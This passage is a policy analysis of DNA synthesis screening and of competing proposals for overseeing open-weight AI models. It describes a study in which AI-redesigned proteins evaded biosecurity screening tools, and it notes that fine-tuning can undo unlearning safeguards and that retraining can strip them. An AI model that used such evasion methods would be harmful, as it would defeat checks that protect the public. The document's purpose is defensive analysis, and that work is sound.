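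Customers want to keep their designs secret, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, gets around both problems by encrypting the orders and the database before comparing them.

IFP and its research partners considered more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged none as promising as DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires made-to-order DNA. The order also gives some evidence of what the buyer intends. Analysts could not tell from Iraq's aluminium tubes whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, but an order for smallpox genes is reason enough to question the buyer.

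### From a voluntary code to a funding rule

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA in the name of an invented company and had it delivered to a house in London. At the time, many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to check sequences and customers, refuse suspicious orders and keep records.

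The IGSC, an industry group, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The estimate measures capacity rather than the number of suppliers. Someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier, so the companies outside the group matter more than their share of capacity suggests.

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) went further. It told agencies to require research grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules, though suppliers could attest to their own compliance. The requirement was due to start in April 2025. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. Epstein and colleagues found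 that some researchers no longer knew which rules applied.

The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

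The penalties and independent tests are improvements, but the policy does not cover people who spend their own money, as Aum Shinrikyo did. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens also has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy also worries that NIST may lack the money for its new duties, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy.

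Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary and resembles the American guidance. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would go further than either country by requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. According to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, the act includes audits and fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027, but health ministers held only a first debate on it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

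| Where | Measure | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2026 policy | Only on recipients of federal life sciences funding, in stages until October 2027 |
| United States | Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | No |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | No |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | No |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | No, the bill has stalled |
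| China | No national screening policy, though some large suppliers belong to the IGSC | No |
| More than 50 countries | Export controls | Yes, for shipping certain sequences abroad |

Export control is the main means of enforcement in most places, as Beal and Alexanian (2025) note in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. It penalises companies for sending dangerous DNA abroad without a licence but does little about domestic buyers. American law also requires official permission to possess the genomes of some dangerous viruses. None of the measures in the table yet requires every supplier in a country to screen every order.

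In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). AI companies give up little by supporting a safeguard that another industry has to run. DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support is more persuasive because they would have to pay for the safeguard, although they would also like their less careful competitors to face the same costs.

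### The weakness that AI exposed

In October 2025 the journal Science published a test of whether AI could defeat the screening software. The researchers came from Microsoft, the DNA manufacturers IDT and Twist Bioscience, several makers of screening tools, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. They used AI to redesign 72 proteins that the software should flag, producing more than 70,000 altered versions, and ran these through four screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the dangerous proteins.

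The tools recognised the natural proteins well but the redesigned ones much less consistently, and some tools missed many of the redesigned ones. After the developers fixed the software, it missed about 3% of the redesigned versions that the researchers thought most likely to work, according to Epstein and colleagues.

The researchers handled the problem much as security specialists handle a new software flaw. They privately told the screening companies and American officials, helped with the fixes, and published only after the companies had distributed them. IBBIS holds the most sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it.

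Nobody has shown that the redesigned proteins would have been dangerous. According to IFP, a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when scientists made them. IFP therefore thinks that suppliers that don't screen orders are a more urgent problem than people using AI to evade screening. But the design tools in the study dated from about 2023, and newer ones may be better at preserving function.

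The repairs seem to have held up reasonably well so far. Microsoft's chief scientific officer gave four repaired tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades (Horvitz, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Screening is easier to repair than the safeguards in an open-weight model, because nobody can update every downloaded copy. A DNA company that updates its screening software protects all its later orders, whichever model the customer used.

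### Suppliers outside the system

IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. About 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU, so rules in those three places would cover more than two-thirds of them. The quality of screening varies a lot, even among companies that do it. In 2024, researchers at MIT asked 38 companies for disguised DNA from a regulated virus, and 36 supplied it. The IGSC called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. That is a reasonable objection to the 36-of-38 result, but IFP says that unpublished tests, some of them run with industry's help, also found screening inadequate.

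IFP's authors worked with a biosecurity specialist to model how much screening would be enough. Going from 10% to 20% of suppliers barely helped, because a determined buyer could easily end up with one that did not screen. The benefits grew quickly above 50 to 60%, and IFP set a target of 80%. A simplified calculation gives a sense of why. If a buyer picks a supplier at random, then

chance that a dangerous order succeeds = 1 − (share of suppliers that screen × share of dangerous orders that screening catches)

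If 80% of suppliers screen and they catch 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier has a 28% chance of being filled. A refused buyer can try another supplier. Suppose half of refusals lead the police to the buyer. A buyer who keeps trying then gets the DNA about 44% of the time, compared with 90% if only a fifth of suppliers screen. If companies refuse orders but never report them, a persistent buyer will eventually succeed. This makes the new American reporting duty at least as important as the refusals.

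These figures also assume that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen. IFP advises against publishing lists of those that do, since a buyer trying to avoid screening could use the list to rule them out. The new US policy creates such a list anyway, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, because grant recipients need to know which suppliers they may use. A law that covered every seller would remove most of this conflict.

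American rules affect some foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules for the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A supplier that sells only to private customers outside the US has no such incentive.

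### What screening costs honest firms

Comparing sequences costs little, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more. In one study that IFP cites, a check by a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check adds 7 to 20% and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. A supplier that skips the check can charge less, and is unlikely to be blamed if something goes wrong, because investigators would struggle to trace the DNA back to it.

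A British analysis put the benefits of mandatory screening at £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a deliberate pandemic, which nobody knows well. Mehta and Hopkins add that large suppliers can absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, so badly written rules could protect the biggest companies from competition.

### Whether DNA-making is spreading too

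NTI (2023) warned that a new generation of desktop machines would soon let laboratories print their own DNA. At the time, nearly all synthetic DNA came from central suppliers, which could screen it. A laboratory with its own machine does not have to order from a supplier. Few such machines are in use so far, but IFP expects them to become more common and to make longer sequences.

The November policy deals with this by requiring new machines to reject any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It does not cover machines that laboratories already own. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back or replace them, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in Wang's report that they do not have to.

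The ability to make DNA is therefore spreading beyond a few suppliers, though much more slowly than AI models are. Manufacturers have to build and sell each machine, so governments can require them to install a lock before the sale. Adding one later is much harder. As of November, Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines.

Sentinel Bio has become more cautious about screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer adequate because laboratory techniques have improved, and that many current screening procedures may have to change as AI agents become more capable. They remain optimistic, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well. Sentinel Bio has promoted screening for years, so it has little reason to exaggerate these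 problems.

### Harms with and without a physical step

Some biological attacks would not require made-to-order DNA, because dangerous microbes already exist in nature and in laboratory collections. IFP considers access to live pathogens about as important to control as access to DNA. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on live pathogens and on contract and automated laboratories, which could do work that a customer lacks the skill to do. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

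Several other dangerous activities also require someone to obtain particular materials. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and chemical weapons and most homemade bombs need certain ingredients. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises EU lawmakers, recommends treating dangerous DNA like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, with licences for approved buyers. But many of these chemicals have large industrial markets, so an order for them reveals less about the buyer's purpose than a DNA sequence does.

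Cyberattacks have no step like ordering DNA, where a supplier can screen the request. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a model, which ordinary programmers also have. Fraud, fake sexual images and political deepfakes lack such a step too. Cloud companies, payment firms and websites can close accounts, but they have no equivalent of a DNA sequence to inspect. The most dependable protection against cyberattacks is to repair the systems that attackers would target.

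## Competing proposals for AI oversight after capability spreads

Repairing the systems that attackers would target takes time and money, so some experts want governments to focus on keeping dangerous models away from attackers. Others think this is impossible or would do more harm than good. The main proposals would restrict the spread of capable models, prepare for that spread, set conditions for publishing weights, or leave models open and put the controls elsewhere. These proposals have more in common than the public debate suggests. They differ most on what should happen when a developer wants to publish a model that tests have shown to be dangerous.

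### Restricting the spread

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a nonproliferation regime to keep terrorists and other malicious groups from getting AI that could help them kill large numbers of people. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft, and technical safeguards would make the models harder to misuse. A separate part of their strategy deals with rival governments, which they expect to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

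Even some opponents accept most of the reasoning behind this regime. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that advanced AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably prevent them, but she disagrees about the remedy. Policies aimed at the frontier can shift to cover whichever training runs are largest and most expensive, while those aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, get harder to enforce every year because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

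Toner compares the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Supporters of restriction can answer that someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run thousands of copies, so tracking chips would limit some large attacks. Chip tracking would do little against someone who wants instructions for one weapon and some help with laboratory errors. Supporters can also settle for delaying open releases. When Toner pressed advocates of nonproliferation, many turned out to want a delay of a year or two, which Toner also favours.

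Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that testing before release can give defenders time, and they consider chip export controls a modest measure. But they think a government that seriously tried to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and eventually license each release. They ask supporters of such a policy to say in advance where they would stop. That request is reasonable, since the June 2026 export order against Anthropic reached far beyond its purpose.

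### Preparing for the spread

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time the lag gives defenders to prepare. Governments can lengthen it by modestly delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. If testers foresee an ability four months before a closed model has it, and an open-weight model matches the closed model six months after that model gains the ability, defenders have ten months. That is enough to repair most software but probably not to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine.

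The idea of adapting society as well as changing AI is older than the present dispute. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for more of this work to complement limits on what models can do. Toner's examples include teaching the operators of power and water systems about AI-driven attacks, stockpiling protective equipment and building capacity to make vaccines quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which mostly can't afford it now, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems.

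Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from earlier security tools. Fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could take down major shopping sites. The comparison may also be too optimistic, because fuzzers find faults, whereas the models AISI tested in 2026 also carried out long attacks.

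The main weakness of this proposal is that it relies on governments to do a lot of ordinary work quickly. Legislators would have to fund it, and agencies would have to coordinate with one another and with thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record so far "underwhelming". They reply that restriction is brittle, because one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. This is a good reason to start preparing, but it doesn't show that the preparations will be ready in time. Toner acknowledges this, writing "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years.

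In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects governments to act only after something has gone wrong, and thinks that may be good enough. He argues that AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times deadlier, so a small attack would probably come first and prompt a ban on open-weight models. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage before then, and thinks campaigning for a ban now would fail anyway.

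Alexander acknowledges the biggest weakness in this argument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also come too late for the model the attackers used, although it could stop developers from publishing more capable ones.

### Making openness conditional

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model's weights only after showing that release was safe enough. Most models would stay freely available. For models above an agreed level of risk, developers could share the weights with vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. They could also provide a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can study a model without downloading it. AI safety institutes would lead in setting the risk levels, possibly with help from security agencies that hold classified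 information about threats.

Weights that only vetted users can download may still leak, as LLaMA's did in 2023. A sandbox avoids this problem but leaves researchers dependent on the developer. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

In November 2026 a Chinese developer helped turn the idea into a procedure. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai. They sort models into three zones:

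| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, or only to vetted users |
| Red | The model crosses a line, for example in helping with biological weapons | Suspends the release and reassesses |

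To choose a zone, the developer assumes that a capable attacker will retrain the model and tests what that attacker could get it to do. The developer then compares the result with what other available models can already do. Tse and colleagues weigh the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they could run it against how well society could withstand the harm. They don't assign numbers to any of these factors.

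If each model is compared with those already available, ten releases could all pass because each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger grows a great deal. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A standard based on society's resilience is harder to apply because, as they accept, the same model may be tolerable in one society and not in another. Published weights reach both at once, so a developer would have to decide which society's hospitals and power grids to use as the standard.

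The most serious objection is that developers would be judging their own products. Z.ai's two-week staged release of GLM-5.3 appears in the framework as a good example, although the published model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Özcan and colleagues would address this with common standards and outside evaluators, so that one company couldn't publish what another had judged too dangerous. Neither proposal can force developers to comply. Still, a leading Chinese company has endorsed written conditions for suspending a release, and Chinese regulators could one day make those conditions compulsory.

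### Keeping models open and governing elsewhere

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought the dispute into American politics. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering measures such as sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling American models (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although they mostly offer closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

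The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models they can study and adapt. They also think relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and put too much power in a few companies. They want governments to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

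According to CyberScoop, security experts replied that low-level criminals, who had lacked the skill for serious attacks, would be among those who benefit most. The signatories answer that more people would be looking for flaws and fixing them. This is plausible for software, where the same tool can find a flaw and help repair it, but the letter gives no evidence that it holds for biology.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement of 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that barring American businesses from using them would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals from using them. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a model might help someone turn a virus into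 a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. The tests would have to cover Chinese models too, and Amodei thinks China might agree because biological weapons also threaten it. Alexander finds the statement ambiguous because it praises open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" but doesn't specify what should happen to those that do.

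Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and many other signatories build products on them. Closed developers would benefit if rules made such models harder to release, which is why David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned of "regulatory capture" in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). These interests are a reason to ask both sides for evidence, but they don't show that either is wrong.

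*The Open-Weight Paradox* is more concerned with countries that can't train their own models. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes argues that if rich countries restricted open-weight models, other countries would have to send their data to foreign companies or find unregulated suppliers. Overseers would then see less of what people were doing.

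Gomes proposes building the controls into AI chips. A tamper-resistant part of each new chip would sign a record of large training runs, which inspectors could check without seeing the model or its data. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would review the records, and regional bodies in Africa, Asia and Latin America would do some of the checking. Several parties would have to approve shutting down chips, so that no single government could use the system against its rivals.

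This plan would miss small but dangerous modifications because the chips would record only training runs above a certain size, which is the same gap Gomes criticises in the EU's compute rules. Another proposed rule would tie the most capable models to approved chips to prevent unauthorised copying. Such models would hardly count as open-weight, because people could no longer freely copy and run them. Gomes replies that controls can be useful without stopping everyone, and that new chips would gradually replace old ones. This defence is reasonable for data centres but weaker for small models, which people can already run on their own computers.

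### Who would do each job

The proposals are easier to compare by who would oversee AI, what that body could compel others to do, and how it would know what was happening.

| Job | Body | Legal powers | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who has what | Cloud companies, reporting to the US Commerce Department | A draft rule of 2024 would require them to identify foreign customers | Customer accounts and large training jobs |
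| Warn | AISI and CAISI | None to demand early access | Tests of published models, and of others by agreement |
| Inspect | EU AI Office | Can demand documents and model access from developers that offer models in the EU | Developers' records and its own tests |
| Inspect | International agency proposed by Gomes | None until governments create it | Signed records from chips |
| Restrict | US Commerce Department | Can license chip exports, but published weights are largely exempt | Exporters' applications and intelligence reports |
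| Restrict | Sites that host models | Can remove files under their own terms | Uploaded models and their descriptions |
| Respond | Cyber and health agencies, with the owners of exposed systems | Mostly advice, funding and existing emergency powers | Reports from victims, developers and investigators |

None of the bodies in the table could list everyone who has downloaded a model and passed it on. The closest substitutes are incident reports and records of who rents computing power.

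#### Customer checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Both would also have to report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Lawfare reports that officials could then take "special measures" against specific threats. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a March 2025 copy of the proposal in the AI policy database AGORA, was still a draft.

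The rule would help officials find a foreign group training a large model, but it would miss American customers and anyone who rented a few chips to run a model someone else had trained. Goemans and colleagues therefore think customer checks look most promising when combined with watching for unusual bursts of computing and automatically scanning some customers' activity.

Suppose 100 of a cloud company's million customers are attackers. A scan that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 90 attackers but also flag about 10,000 innocent customers. If the company investigated only customers flagged by two independent scans of that quality, it would investigate 81 attackers and about 100 innocent customers. In practice the scans wouldn't be fully independent, because a legitimate security tester would often set off both. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that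 monitoring on this scale would be legally and commercially workable, especially when customers keep their work confidential.

#### Registers of incidents

Tse and colleagues recommend shared systems for early warning and incident response, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded models. The European and American laws that require incident reports rely mostly on developers to file them. When someone uses an open-weight model in an attack, the victim or an investigator will usually know about it before the developer does.

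A useful register would take reports from these people and from the sites that host models. It would record which model the attacker used, whether someone had modified it, and how investigators knew. The evidence matters because attackers can remove the watermarks and other signals that identify a model. The NCSC did not publish this information for the attacks of autumn 2026. With it, officials could judge whether delaying open releases would have helped.

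Incidents will also cross borders. In essays published by Brookings, American and Chinese experts who meet regularly on AI and security have examined whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by groups that neither government controls. Sharing reports of such misuse would probably be easier to agree on than inspections, since neither side would have to open its laboratories.

#### Government-funded safer models

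Governments could also pay for open-weight models that are harder to misuse. The industry letter makes a similar request, for public investment in datasets and testing tools, and governments could make safety a condition of the funding. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to fix afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some methods for making a trained model "forget" dangerous knowledge.

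Filtering doesn't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for help with it. It also suits biology better than hacking, because much of the knowledge a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge. Researchers are working on training dangerous abilities into separate parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the public version, but so far they have shown this only on a small scale.

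A safer public model would mainly give schools, hospitals and poorer countries a good model without adding much to the danger. Their access to it would make stricter rules for riskier models easier to accept, though attackers could still choose another model.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Kapoor and Narayanan put the lag at a few months at most and conclude that restriction can't give defenders much time. Alexander puts it at about six months and treats that as useful warning. They disagree mainly about what defenders can do with the time, which varies by field, and less about the length of the lag. A few months may be plenty for a browser maker that updates weekly, but too little for a hospital with old equipment or for anyone developing a vaccine.

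Whether defence keeps up is also a factual question, though nobody can answer it for AI in general. The history of security tools supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view on software, at least over the long run. Amodei's concern about biology is harder to dismiss. Tests before release and good incident records would narrow this disagreement and show whether spending on resilience was making hospitals and power companies safer.

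Better evidence won't settle who should hold power over AI. Someone who fears companies more than terrorists could accept every measurement of the danger and still oppose restrictions. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for military dominance or repression. The letter's signatories fear dependence on a few companies, while Kapoor and Narayanan worry about presidents who use emergency powers to control what people may publish. Alexander expects open-weight models to become unsustainable, but still thinks they could determine whether people own their AI or use it on a company's terms.

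Access for poorer countries raises a similar conflict. These countries may gain the most from free models, because they can't train their own, and suffer the most from attacks, because their hospitals and networks often have weaker defences. Under most of these proposals, governments and companies in richer countries would decide how to balance access against the risk of attacks. Gomes would give poorer countries a say through regional bodies, but this would slow down a system that may have only months to act.
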